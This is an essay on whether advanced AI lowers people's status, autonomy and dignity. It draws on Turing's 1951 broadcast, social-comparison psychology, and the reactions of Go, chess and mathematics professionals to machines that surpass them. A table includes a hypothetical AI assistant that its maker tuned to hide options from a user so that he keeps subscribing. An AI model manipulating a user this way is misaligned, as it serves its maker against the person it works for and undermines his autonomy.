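# Effects of advanced AI on human status, autonomy and dignity, and whether it matters how people experience them

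## What it would mean for AI to diminish people

Advanced artificial intelligence might lower people's standing, freedom or worth even if it did them no other harm. This possibility would remain even if engineers dealt with all the better-known risks, such as human extinction or machines escaping human control. Discussion usually concerns superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Some writers hold that people would lose something important by living alongside such a system, even if it cured their diseases and did what they told it. Others regard the supposed loss as wounded vanity, and a few think that some humbling would do people good.

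The British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, raised the matter on BBC radio in 1951. His talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, was the third in a series of five by pioneers of British computing. Jones (2004) traces its history in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. The Third Programme, a highbrow evening service whose broadcasts drew around 90,000 listeners, aired the talk on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July. No recording survives, but Turing's script and a BBC transcript do.

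Turing spent most of his talk arguing that a digital computer with enough storage and the right programme could behave like a brain. Near the end he turned to people who oppose the idea of a thinking machine only because they dislike it, and he conceded that there was something to dislike. A machine that could think might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people managed to keep the machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at well-chosen moments, Turing said that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

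### A machine that obeys

Turing's worry differs from fears of an AI takeover because he supposes that the machines stay subservient. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work), describes a takeover as potentially a loss of humanity's control over its future, and reports that researchers tend to think it would be an ethical catastrophe. The usual remedy is alignment, which means giving the system goals that fit human goals so that it has no reason to disempower anyone. The paper adds that an aligned system would also be dangerous, since it would give enormous power to whichever humans it served, and they might be thoughtless or malicious. Turing's worry would remain even if people could switch the machines off and nobody misused them, because the machines would still think better than people do.

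Turing voiced the fear of takeover in another talk from about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", where he expected machines at some stage to "take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, compares the two passages and finds that the BBC talk concerns whether another kind of thing could surpass humans in intelligence, while "A Heretical Theory" concerns whether building such machines would be sensible.

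*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on law, similarly distinguishes the operational dangers of superintelligence, such as systems that elude constraint or develop goals unlike ours, from an "ontological" danger, "the erosion of human exceptionalism". It claims only that if intelligence stops being uniquely human, moral and legal orders that rest on its uniqueness will need reinterpretation. A legal order can need reinterpretation without anyone under it becoming worse off, so the claim identifies a worry but does not yet establish a loss.

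Turing compared the prospect of machines overtaking people to the possibility that pigs or rats might, which he said poses a similar "danger and humiliation". People don't worry about pigs or rats, he said, because they don't expect the animals to overtake them for several million years, if ever. He thought that thinking machines, if they came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote". (Machines have since surpassed the best human players of chess and Go.) He also refused to offer the usual comfort that machines would always lack some human characteristic, because he believed that no such limit existed.

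A year earlier, Turing had treated the same feeling as an obstacle to clear thought. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which introduced what became the Turing test, discusses a series of objections to thinking machines. One, which Turing named "Heads in the Sand", is that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. Turing wrote that people like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would most like this superiority shown to be necessary, since then there is no danger of Man "losing his commanding position". He expected the feeling to be strong in intellectual people, because they value thinking more highly than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the argument was not substantial enough to require refutation and that consolation would be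 more appropriate, which he suggested people might seek "in the transmigration of souls".

Turing's reply is a fair answer to the argument he was considering, because disliking a conclusion is no evidence against it. But someone who fully accepts that machines can think may still ask whether people would lose anything as a result, and by offering consolation Turing partly concedes that they would. In a 1948 report quoted by Gonçalves, he had dismissed an earlier version of the objection as "purely emotional", but that does not settle whether the emotion is justified.

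Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant any of this. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's writings, dismissed the 1951 predictions as "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot found "gentle mockery" in them, with a serious edge, and thought Turing seemed almost to welcome the lesson. Gonçalves proposes a third reading, that Turing was satirising intellectuals who would sacrifice independent thought to keep their power. On this account, Turing hoped machines would mechanise intellectual work, turn intellectuals into ordinary people and help distribute power, so that everyone else would gain the standing intellectuals lost. The account fits the remarks of 1948 and 1950, which single out intellectuals, better than it fits the BBC talk, in which machines humble the whole species.

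Martin Armstrong, who reviewed the talk for the BBC weekly *The Listener*, denied that there was anything to be humbled by. In a passage that Jones reproduces, he wrote that he disliked the idea of a thinking machine because it misused words, not because it frightened him. He held that to say a machine thinks is to define thought as a mechanical process. If he was right, falling behind a computer might be no more humbling than losing a race to an aeroplane, and Turing himself saw no reason to penalise anyone for losing such a race. Still, a person whose work a machine does better can lose clients and reputation, whether or not we call what the machine does thinking.

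### Status, autonomy and dignity

"Diminish" covers several kinds of loss, and they come apart in ordinary life.

Status is where a person stands relative to others in ability (how well she does things), esteem (how highly others think of her), power (how far she can get her way when others want something else) or moral claims (how much her interests and rights count). A person can lose one kind of status and keep another. A retired prime minister, for example, may keep the public's esteem for decades after losing power. If the machine Turing imagined were built, people would lose their rank in ability but keep their rank in power, since they could still turn it off.

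How much a being's moral claims count depends on what philosophers call moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if and only if it counts morally in its own right, at least a little, so that others have some moral reason to treat it in certain ways whatever the consequences for anyone else. A dog has moral status if there is some reason to spare it suffering for its own sake, whatever its owner feels. Many people also think that a child's interests count for more than a dog's, which is a difference in moral status, not esteem. A superintelligence would lower people's standing in this respect only if its interests really did count for more than theirs, though people might act as if they did even if they didn't.

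Autonomy means directing one's own life by one's own values, with a true enough picture of one's situation. It fails if somebody else does the directing, if the values come from manipulation, or if the picture is false. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), a paper that treats the loss of autonomy to AI as an existential risk, adds a political element, that a free person does not live in servitude, subject to another's arbitrary power. Political philosophers use the word "domination" for a closely related condition, being subject to a power that could interfere in one's choices and that one does not control, whether or not it ever interferes. It helps to distinguish domination from a lack of self-direction, because a subject whose king happens never to interfere may direct her life very well from day to day and still be dominated.

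Dignity, in the broadest sense, is a worth or rank that others must respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dignity lists universal human worth, social rank and personal integrity among the word's meanings, and leaves open at the outset whether they are connected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* treats human dignity as a claim about human status that is meant to unify ethical, legal and political practice. The choice of meaning makes a large difference for AI, because the arrival of something higher can lower a person's rank but not the worth that everyone has simply by being human. Others can still fail to respect that worth.

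Consider the best player in a small-town chess club. A stronger player moves to the town and beats her every week. She has lost status in ability, and probably some esteem, but she runs her life as before and nobody owes her an apology. A surgeon who cannot stop gambling has a different trouble. His skill and reputation are intact and his colleagues treat him properly, yet every weekend he does what he has resolved not to do, and so he lacks autonomy in a part of his life that matters to him. Now take a company director who goes into hospital. The doctors tell her everything and follow her decisions about treatment, but they discuss her body in front of students as though she were a piece of equipment. She keeps her position and makes her own choices, and she has a fair complaint about her dignity. (If dignity is a worth that nobody can lose, the complaint is that the doctors failed to respect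 it.)

Turing's wording blurs another difference between the chess player and the director. He spoke of people feeling "humbled" and, in the next sentence, of "humiliation", much as Sigmund Freud had spoken of three blows to human self-love. Humility is seeing one's limits accurately and accepting them, and the chess player may learn some from her defeats. Humiliation is treatment, or a position, that gives a person good reason to feel her self-respect injured. The director has such a reason, but the chess player does not unless her opponent gloats.

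### Losing something and feeling the loss

Actual diminishment is losing status, autonomy or dignity, and felt diminishment is believing or feeling that one has lost them. Turing touched on both when he wrote in 1950 of a commanding position that people might lose and spoke in 1951 of how they would feel. Either kind can occur without the other, so there are four possible cases: both, actual only, felt only, and neither.

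| | Feels diminished | Does not feel diminished |
|---|---|---|
| **Diminished in fact** | A publisher gives its foreign novels to an AI system and keeps its veteran translator on to correct punctuation. Colleagues stop asking for her opinion, and she notices. | A man lets an AI assistant choose his news and plan his career. Its maker has tuned it to keep him subscribing, so it hides options that would lead him elsewhere. He has never been happier. |
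| **Not diminished in fact** | A job applicant believes that a program rejected her application unread. In fact a manager read it with care and chose someone more experienced. | A retired engineer asks an AI system for train connections. It is faster than he is with a timetable. He picks the destination and thinks no more about it. |

A person can be in more than one of these positions at once. The translator has lost esteem, but if the new job leaves her afternoons free to write her own book, she may have gained some control over her life.

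The contented subscriber resembles the "happy slave" discussed in *When Autonomy Breaks*. Slave owners in the American South defended slavery by claiming that some slaves were happy, and that food, shelter and education made up for their lost freedom. The paper uses this example to argue that no reward can adequately compensate for a loss of autonomy. The example is much better support for a weaker conclusion, that it is very hard to believe contentment settles the matter, since a slave who felt content would still lack something of great importance. But slavery also meant ownership and violence, so lost autonomy is not the only thing that made the bargain wrong. People accept small losses of autonomy for pay whenever they sign an employment contract, and few of them are making a mistake. The subscriber's case falls somewhere between slavery and employment, because he can cancel, but only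 if he finds out what the assistant has been doing.

The job applicant's error is simpler because she is mistaken about a plain fact, and reading the manager's notes would correct it. Until then, her distress is real, and the company may have good reason to prevent it.

An amateur mathematician who learns that an AI has proved the theorem she had worked on for years is harder to classify. She feels smaller, though her friends think as well of her as before and she is still free to spend her evenings on mathematics. Whether she has lost standing depends on her comparison group, meaning those she measures herself against. She has dropped a place among all things that prove theorems but not among amateur mathematicians, and it is not obvious that the broader ranking should matter to her. Turing's obedient machine would put the whole species in her position.

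Three questions remain. Would an AI that obeyed people and treated them well actually reduce their status, autonomy or dignity? If it humbled them, could that be good? And do people's feelings about the change count in judging it, given that the contented subscriber and the distressed applicant are both wrong about what has happened to them?

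## How being outperformed affects a person's standing

Whether the amateur mathematician counts the AI as a rival depends on how people judge their own abilities. Psychologists have studied this since Leon Festinger proposed his theory of social comparison in 1954. According to the theory, people have a basic need to evaluate their abilities and opinions. As *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* restates it, they look to others when they have no clear objective measure. A runner can time herself with a stopwatch, but a man who wonders whether he is funny has no such measure, so he thinks of the funny people he knows.

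Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, describe comparison with another person in three steps. A person picks someone to compare herself with, picks an ability they share, and judges her own ability against her impression of the other's. For example, a young woman who wonders how well she tells stories thinks of how compelling her friends' stories usually are. She doesn't always choose whom to compare herself with, since hearing a friend's brilliant anecdote can force the comparison on her. Comparing upward, with someone better, usually lowers a person's opinion of herself, and comparing downward usually raises it, as long as the other person seems moderately similar to her.

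Similarity helps explain why losing to a close rival hurts more than losing to a distant one. A violinist who loses an orchestra place to a classmate has to admit that someone with the same teacher and the same hours of practice did better. She can learn much less about what she could have achieved from a famous soloist's playing. She may not mind that the classmate is also a better cook, because she doesn't care about cooking. The psychologist Abraham Tesser's theory of self-evaluation maintenance describes how people protect their self-esteem in such situations. HIIG's *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), an article from a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, cites him for one common defence, withdrawing from the person who did better.

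A superintelligence would be far more capable than any person, and it would also be a different kind of thing. The size of the gap in ability seems to give people little protection from the hurt of being outperformed. *The associations between social comparison on social media*, a study of young adults, found that more extreme upward comparisons went with lower self-esteem and more depressive symptoms, whereas comparisons with people slightly above oneself, balanced by downward ones, were unlikely to do much harm. These findings are correlations, and unhappy people may dwell more on those far above them. Still, if losing to an AI hurts less than losing to a person, this is probably because people see the AI as a different kind of thing, rather than because it is so much more capable.

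### Three chess players and an engine

A good is positional when its value to someone depends on how much of it she has compared with others. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term and Robert Frank developed the idea. A warm coat is mostly not positional, since it keeps its owner warm however many neighbours have one. First prize in a tournament is entirely positional. Skill at chess is partly positional, because a player can enjoy both finding a beautiful move and being the best in her club.

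A simple formula captures both parts:

felt standing = own ability + *s* × (own ability − average of the comparison group)

*s* measures how much a person cares about comparison. Someone with an *s* of zero cares only about how well she plays. If a chess engine rated 3600 joins three human players rated 2800, 2600 and 2400, the average rating rises from 2600 to 2850. With *s* at 0.5, the players' positions change as follows.

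| Player's rating | Gap from average before | Gap after | Felt standing before | Felt standing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2800 | +200 | −50 | 2900 | 2775 |
| 2600 | 0 | −250 | 2600 | 2475 |
| 2400 | −200 | −450 | 2300 | 2175 |

Every gap falls by 250 points, and every player's felt standing falls by 125. Nobody plays worse, and the order among the humans is unchanged. The whole loss comes from counting the engine as a member of the group. A player who ignores the engine loses no felt standing. If a player gives it a tenth of the weight of a person, the average rises by only about 32 points.

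The size of the group matters too. In a club of 99 people who average 2600, a single engine raises the average by 10 points. But software is easy to copy, and it is unclear whether an engine on every member's phone counts as one rival or as 99. The formula also leaves out any special value in being first, which might make the engine's arrival matter a lot to the champion and hardly at all to the player in fiftieth place.

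### Whether people treat machines as rivals

In 2019 Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni published 11 studies of how people react to losing work to robots. The studies had over 2,000 participants in total, from Europe and North America (Technical University of Munich, *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people*, 2019). Participants read about a firm that would replace its staff with either new employees or robots. They were randomly assigned to think about other people's jobs or to imagine losing their own (Boston University, *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot*, 2019). *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of those thinking about other people's jobs preferred human replacements, compared with only 40% of those imagining the loss of their own.

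A later study in the series measured sadness, anger and frustration, and found the same reversal. The researchers' explanation was that people compare themselves less with machines, so a robot threatens their self-worth less than a human successor does. In support of this, the threat also shrank when participants imagined a human successor who relied on AI, perhaps because they could attribute the successor's advantage to the software.

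The same people thought robots were the greater threat to their future employment. In a summary by Rotterdam School of Management (2019), Puntoni says people realise that the gap between their abilities and a robot's may be permanent. Participants who preferred the robot found it less upsetting despite expecting worse economic consequences, so they were not simply complacent.

The studies show that being replaced by a robot hurts less than being replaced by a person, but it may still hurt a good deal. Participants could only choose between two ways of losing a job, and in 2019 many of them probably pictured a robotic arm on an assembly line. More recent research, described in ScienceBlog's *AI Job Losses Trigger Different Spending Than Human Layoffs*, suggests that the two losses differ in kind, since replacement by AI threatened people's sense of control and replacement by another person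 threatened their need to belong. *AI versus Human Sources of Earnings Risk and Perceived Economic Well-Being* (You, 2026), an experiment registered in August 2026, should separate the effect of a loss's source from the effect of its size. Every participant faces the same risk of a 40% fall in earnings, from either an AI or a person, and reports how satisfied they are with their finances and where they think they stand economically.

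People can be more confident that they could outdo a piece of creative work when they are told that an AI, rather than another person, made it. Reich and Teeny ran seven main experiments and four supplementary ones between June 2024 and February 2025, with 6,801 participants in all. They showed everyone in an experiment the same kind of work, told some that an AI had made it and others that a fellow survey-taker had, and asked how confident people were that they could do better. The table gives the size of the difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

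| Work shown | Participants | Extra confidence when people thought an AI made it (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 400 | 0.27 |
| Pencil drawing | 399 | 0.56 |
| Poem | 400 | 0.49 |
| Short story | 400 | 0.67 |
| Cartoon caption | 401 | 0.45 |
| Good or bad cartoon caption | 802 | 0.24 |
| Short story or factual paragraph | 802 | 0.62 for the story, no difference for the facts |

Readers of a Robert Frost poem were more confident that they could write a better one when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a fellow survey-taker had (3.74 against 2.91 on a seven-point scale). Their greater confidence did not reflect better work. When participants wrote their own captions after seeing a cartoon caption, three judges who did not know which group each person was in found the two groups' captions equally funny.

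Participants do seem to have compared themselves with the AI. They thought AI was worse than people at creative work, which is why its poem or joke reassured them. They thought it was about as good as a person at factual writing, and there the label made no difference. None of the seven main experiments tested an AI that participants believed to be better than people, the case that matters most for superintelligence. Two supplementary experiments, each with 800 people, came closer. Participants felt less confident when the researchers described an AI as emotionally deep or authentic than when the researchers described it as lacking those qualities. The reassurance therefore depends on people's low opinion of AI, which can change.

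Experiments on losing to a machine give mixed results. The Cornell Daily Sun's *When It's Humans Versus Robots, People Don't Like to Lose* (2019) reported that defeat by a robot hurt participants' confidence. In the two studies in *Human vs. machine*, Spatola and Normand (2020) led people to believe that an artificial agent had done better or worse than they had. One study used a test of suppressing automatic responses, and the other used an intelligence test. People who thought the agent had beaten them did better afterwards, as long as it did not make them feel uncomfortable or threatened.

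HIIG's article describes an experiment in which 797 people imagined finishing a poker tournament level with, or behind, a human or an AI. The researchers then asked how willing they would be to work with that opponent on an unrelated task. Participants were generally more willing to work with the AI than with the human, but if the AI had beaten them, they trusted it much less and rated it as less competent. Since the AI had outplayed them, the lower competence rating is easier to explain as injured pride than as a sober reading of the evidence, though the article reports ratings of the AI and not of the participants' own self-esteem.

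People may differ in whether they see themselves as competing with AI. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) presented ten studies of people who see relations between humans and AI as zero-sum, where one side's gain is the other's loss. These beliefs made AI seem more threatening to human identity, and people responded by denying its competence and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when the AI was superior or the task was one that humans also do, and weaker when the task was dangerous.

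### Changing what counts

People can also protect their standing by changing which abilities they care about. Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) found that an AI's victory over a human Go champion threatened people's view of humanity as rational and refined. In three further studies, people prompted to compare humans with machines put more value on other qualities, such as emotional responsiveness.

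Santoro and Monin developed this idea in *The AI Effect* (2023). Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes how they listed ten attributes that AI shares with humans, such as using logic and language, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. About 800 others then read an article on either advances in AI or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings than those who read about trees. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to give the shared attributes lower ratings, but they still regarded abilities such as logic as central to human nature, even where people no longer excel at them.

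The same pattern appeared across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants in total, so it is probably not a fluke. How long it will last is another matter. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made AI familiar, and they wonder whether people will become inured to its advances. Nor is the list of distinctive attributes secure. It includes humour, and an AI wrote the joke in Reich and Teeny's first experiment. (It was about a depressed antidepressant pill, and humour may be safe for a while.)

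A newer set of studies finds a similar retreat in career plans, but towards creative skills. Across nine studies with 2,320 people, Monica Gamez-Djokic, Adam Waytz and Maryam Kouchaki found that a perceived threat from automation led people to favour these skills over both technical and social ones, according to the abstract reproduced in Lewis (2025), *Great Work*. PsyPost's *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* describes one study in which participants chose skills to highlight in a cover letter. Those who had read about automation picked creative skills more often than those who had read about foreign workers. Monin had expected employers to seek interpersonal skills instead. Both strategies assume that some valuable ability will remain beyond AI, but Turing denied that any such ability exists.

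### What surveys have measured

Large surveys mostly ask about jobs, an imperfect proxy for people's sense of their own worth. *What is Work For?* (2026) asked workers how likely AI or automation was to replace their own job within 10 years. Among white-collar workers, 40% answered "certain", "very likely" or "somewhat likely", compared with 29% of manual and service workers. This reverses the pattern of earlier waves of automation. The result fits Turing's guess that intellectual people would mind thinking machines most, but it may only show that white-collar workers have noticed which tasks AI does well.

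*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* found that 37,079 people surveyed in 38 European countries tended to think AI replaces more labour than it creates, and that those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy. In experiments in Britain and the United States, each with about 1,200 people, portraying AI as replacing labour had a similar effect. This suggests that people see the prospect of being replaced as a fault in how society treats them as well as a threat to their income, although the questions were about politics, not self-worth.

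People can expect to keep their jobs and still fear that their work will matter less. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) therefore separates the fear of losing a job from "loss of status/position", the worry that roles like one's own may become less valued or less central. In a related survey experiment by Nikolova, crediting work to AI modestly reduced how meaningful people found the task and made them 13% less likely to contribute a slogan of their own.

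That result appears to conflict with one of Reich and Teeny's. They had participants read a story and then offered them a chance to write one. Of those who thought an AI had written the story they read, 23.5% accepted, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had written it. Both results could be right. Reading an AI's mediocre story may make someone think she could do better, while knowing that an AI can produce slogans on demand may make her doubt that anyone needs hers.

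### Whether only standing among humans matters

People have long lived with machines that surpass them in some way, and they don't feel humbled by a crane's strength. If people want the respect of other people and some influence over them, then only the human ranking matters, and the chess engine in the example doesn't change that ranking. Chess federations keep engines out of human tournaments, and a grandmaster's admirers don't seem to think less of her because an engine can beat her. AI also cannot lower everybody's rank among humans, because someone must always come first.

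AI can still change who comes first when people use it as a tool. Suppose the weakest of the three chess players gets to use the engine and so plays at 3600. The group's average rises to 3000, and the player rated 2800 goes from 200 points above it to 200 below. That 400-point drop is larger than when the engine was a fourth rival, and this time a person has overtaken her. *The Comparative Trap* (2026) describes a similar effect. People who are prone to comparing themselves with others tend to worry about being left behind when they see others gain a lot from working with AI. The study also links their habit of comparison to problematic use of AI.

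AI may also change how people treat one another. *AI-induced dehumanization* found that when machines show social and emotional abilities, people credit them with something like a human mind and then see other people, particularly employees, as less human. Various forms of mistreatment followed. The effect weakened when the machines also had abilities that no human has. According to PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort*, seeing highly capable robots increased people's preference for hierarchy at work, but only if they had first read that society was disordered and lacked adequate laws. These findings concern esteem and power among humans, so they matter even to someone who cares only about how humans rank against each other.

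Pay and esteem might also come to depend on how people compare with machines. A translator whose publisher gave its foreign novels to an AI system may still be the best in the country, but the publisher now compares her fee with the cost of running the program instead of comparing her with other translators. All translators' incomes can fall this way while their ranking stays the same. Simmons raises a related possibility, that lawyers and financial analysts will earn less while teachers and caregivers gain money and respect. AI would then redistribute standing among occupations.

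Esteem seems slow to shift from people to the machines that outperform them. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that readers rated a piece of writing lower once they learned that a machine had produced it, even after reading about how capable such machines are. This protects a poet whose readers want a poem by a person, but does little for a translator of washing-machine manuals, whose readers only want to know how to use the appliance.

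## What happened in fields where machines overtook the best people

Go professionals have lived for ten years with programs they cannot beat, and chess professionals for about twice as long. Research mathematicians began to face something similar in 2026. The experience of these three groups is better evidence than an imagined poker tournament, because they had built their lives on the ability in question.

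### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean who was among the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019. According to CNN (2019), he said he retired because he would not be at the top even if he became number one "through frantic efforts", since there was now "an entity that cannot be defeated". He was comparing himself with the program as well as with other people, so no success against human players could put him first.

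Lee took little comfort from the game he won, which he thought he owed to a bug. Kim (2026) reports in *Lee Sedol: AI's Go Is Divine* that Lee later said he would never have played his celebrated winning move against a human. He played it only to make the program malfunction, and it was the only time in his career that he knowingly went against his beliefs about how to play.

Lee has since described a loss that has less to do with rank. In an interview with Yeon (2026), *I Too Lost My Job to AI*, he said he had wanted to advance the game and inspire others by showing where it might go. Once players had to study AI and follow it, he could no longer do this, and the work lost its meaning for him. He had learned Go as an art with no right answers, and now players study with something close to an answer sheet. Keeping programs out of tournaments protects a champion's rank, but it can't restore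 the role Lee wanted.

This is one man's account, and he may have reinterpreted his decision over the years. He doesn't sound bitter. He told Yeon that he would certainly play AlphaGo again and that it was an honour to be the first to face it, though he wished he had prepared better. He recalls that AlphaGo made him feel players had been "frogs in a well", a Korean idiom for people who mistake the little they can see for the whole world (*Rivals reunite in Seoul a decade after AlphaGo showdown*, The Korea Herald, 2026). Since retiring he has written, designed board games and taught at a university, and he says he is still looking for his main occupation.

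Most professional Go players kept playing, and they got better. In a 2023 study described in Scientific American, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate a player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. The smaller the gap, the better the decision. Average quality stayed about level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017.

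The researchers also recorded how early in each game a player departed from every sequence of moves in the earlier games. Players began to do this sooner after AlphaGo. New moves had on average been worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but afterwards they were associated with better decisions.

The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw an AI's games, but a coincidence is unlikely after 66 years of little change. It is harder to say what the players gained, because a program sets the standard and a player who memorises a program's openings will score well whether or not he understands them. The results show that human play improved, and they are compatible with Lee's complaint about the answer sheet.

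Seoul Shinmun's *Lee Sedol on the tenth anniversary of the AlphaGo match* (2026) also reports Lee's view that the best players have increased their lead over the rest because they make the best use of AI. Lee counts himself among those who have fallen behind. In Jang (2026), *After AlphaGo, New Human Moves*, he calls the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, widely regarded as today's best player, the difference between heaven and earth.

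### Chess after engines

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and for about twenty years no human has had a realistic chance against the best engines. People kept playing, and in December 2022 Chess.com, a website where people play each other, announced that it had passed 100 million members. That figure counts accounts, many of them idle, and the pandemic and the television drama *The Queen's Gambit* contributed a lot to the growth. The figure doesn't show that engines helped chess, but it counts against the prediction that people lose interest in a game once machines have mastered it.

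Top chess players have kept their status too. Magnus Carlsen, who became world champion in 2013, is one of the most famous players in history, although a program on a spectator's phone could beat him. He has stayed famous even though broadcasts show an engine's evaluation beside the board, which lets beginners see at once when Carlsen has blundered.

### Mathematics and programming in 2026

Mathematics has no rule that excludes machines. In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted its technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture. That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems whose main results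 had not changed for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, and complained that the company had not said how many attempts failed.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. Respekt's *OpenAI právě podnikla kobercový nálet na matematiku* counts 377 new proofs among them. It classes about a third as important proofs of widely known conjectures, another third as significant within a single field, and the rest as minor results or variants. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit says in his blog post *Slopocalypse* that OpenAI had tried the model on 4,000 open problems. If OpenAI published all its successes, the model failed on roughly nine problems in ten, though no human mathematician could have solved the ones it solved in a lifetime.

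Many of the results still need checking. The usual way to check a long proof by computer is to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026) says that about 300 of the results have been formally verified. The Economist, quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), found that only 127 of the papers came with checking code, though the two counts may cover different things. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that some papers later needed correction or withdrawal.

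The next result was much more firmly verified. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had made it with Claude, Anthropic's model. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Fields medallist James Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and he noted that nobody yet fully understood it.

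Many mathematicians reacted to the October papers with grief. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, said he had cried so hard that he woke his daughter. Every major open problem he had mentioned in public had been solved overnight. Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, and his group was making about one breakthrough a year. He compared the experience to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton, only for a rich company to dynamite the site and hand over the bones. Daily Maverick took these statements from a blog, Proofs and Prompts, that had gathered well over a hundred testimonies by mid-October. People who were less upset had less reason to write to the blog, so the testimonies are evidence of how severe the distress could be, but not of how common it was.

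Rank explains only part of how mathematicians have reacted. Revue21's *Maths et IA* finds some injured pride, and cites what the philosopher Günther Anders called "Promethean shame", the shame of seeing our own creations surpass us. Steven Strogatz of Cornell admits that mathematicians are losing the chance to be the hero who first solves a problem and explains it to everyone else. But he also told Die Zeit that much of the meaning lay in struggling with a problem together, on walks or at a blackboard, according to Deutschlandfunk's *KI bedroht die Mathematik und stürzt Forscher in Sinnkrisen* (2026). Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student, grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her problem, but said she did not mourn the answer itself. She does not seem to be chasing glory, since in *Mathematicians need to act* she praises colleagues who label an original proof "folklore"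 because they feel its techniques belong to everyone.

Terence Tao's reaction is notable because he had been keen to work with AI. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how he spent months in 2025 with DeepMind researchers, trying its AlphaEvolve system on a new problem every day or two. Yet the October release horrified him because it destroyed years of patient work by students and postdocs, and he remarked that one cannot unhear a spoiler.

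Other mathematicians are pleased. Matt Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI "a fantastic tool" for him personally and has used it to prove new theorems. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London used a model to do in a day routine work that would once have taken weeks, and found himself "increasingly playing the role of conductor". Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians, many of them optimistic about their own work. One, Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, was impressed when ChatGPT built an example he could hardly have found otherwise, which he needed for one part of a larger project that remained his.

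Baker says AI suits him "at this stage in my career", and a secure post surely helps. Tristan Humbert, who was applying for postdoctoral jobs, spent the morning after the release rewriting a research plan that had become obsolete. But security can't fully explain how mathematicians react, since Alain Valette has 46 years of research behind him and says he stands among ruins. It may matter more whether the AI does part of someone's project or finishes it for him. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, had twice worked for some time on a problem that a model then solved at its first attempt. He found the experience "not particularly pleasant".

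Willison writes that mathematicians online are having "a collective burst of Deep Blue", a term programmers already used for the dread they feel as AI takes over their craft. It is named after the chess computer that played Kasparov. Lee Sedol unintentionally showed what causes this dread. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* describes how he talked to an AI system for about 20 minutes and got a working Go program that he thinks is strong enough to beat AlphaGo, his opponent in 2016. He had tried to make software with AI before but failed because he lacked technical knowledge, which is much of what programmers are paid for.

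### Whether human achievements lose their value

These people may be right that they have lost something but wrong about what it is. In her book *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement consists of a difficult process that competently causes a product. A process is difficult if it takes a lot of effort, and it competently causes the product if the person understands what she is doing well enough for her success to be more than luck. The product need not be useful. Someone who climbs a mountain and comes back down has still achieved something.

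By this standard, doing something unaided is no less of an achievement because a machine has also done it. A marathon is as hard to run as it was before cars. Zaremsky's four years were difficult, and he reached his partial results by his own skill, so they are achievements whatever a model did later. Proving the Boone–Higman conjecture next year without looking at the AI's proof would also be an achievement.

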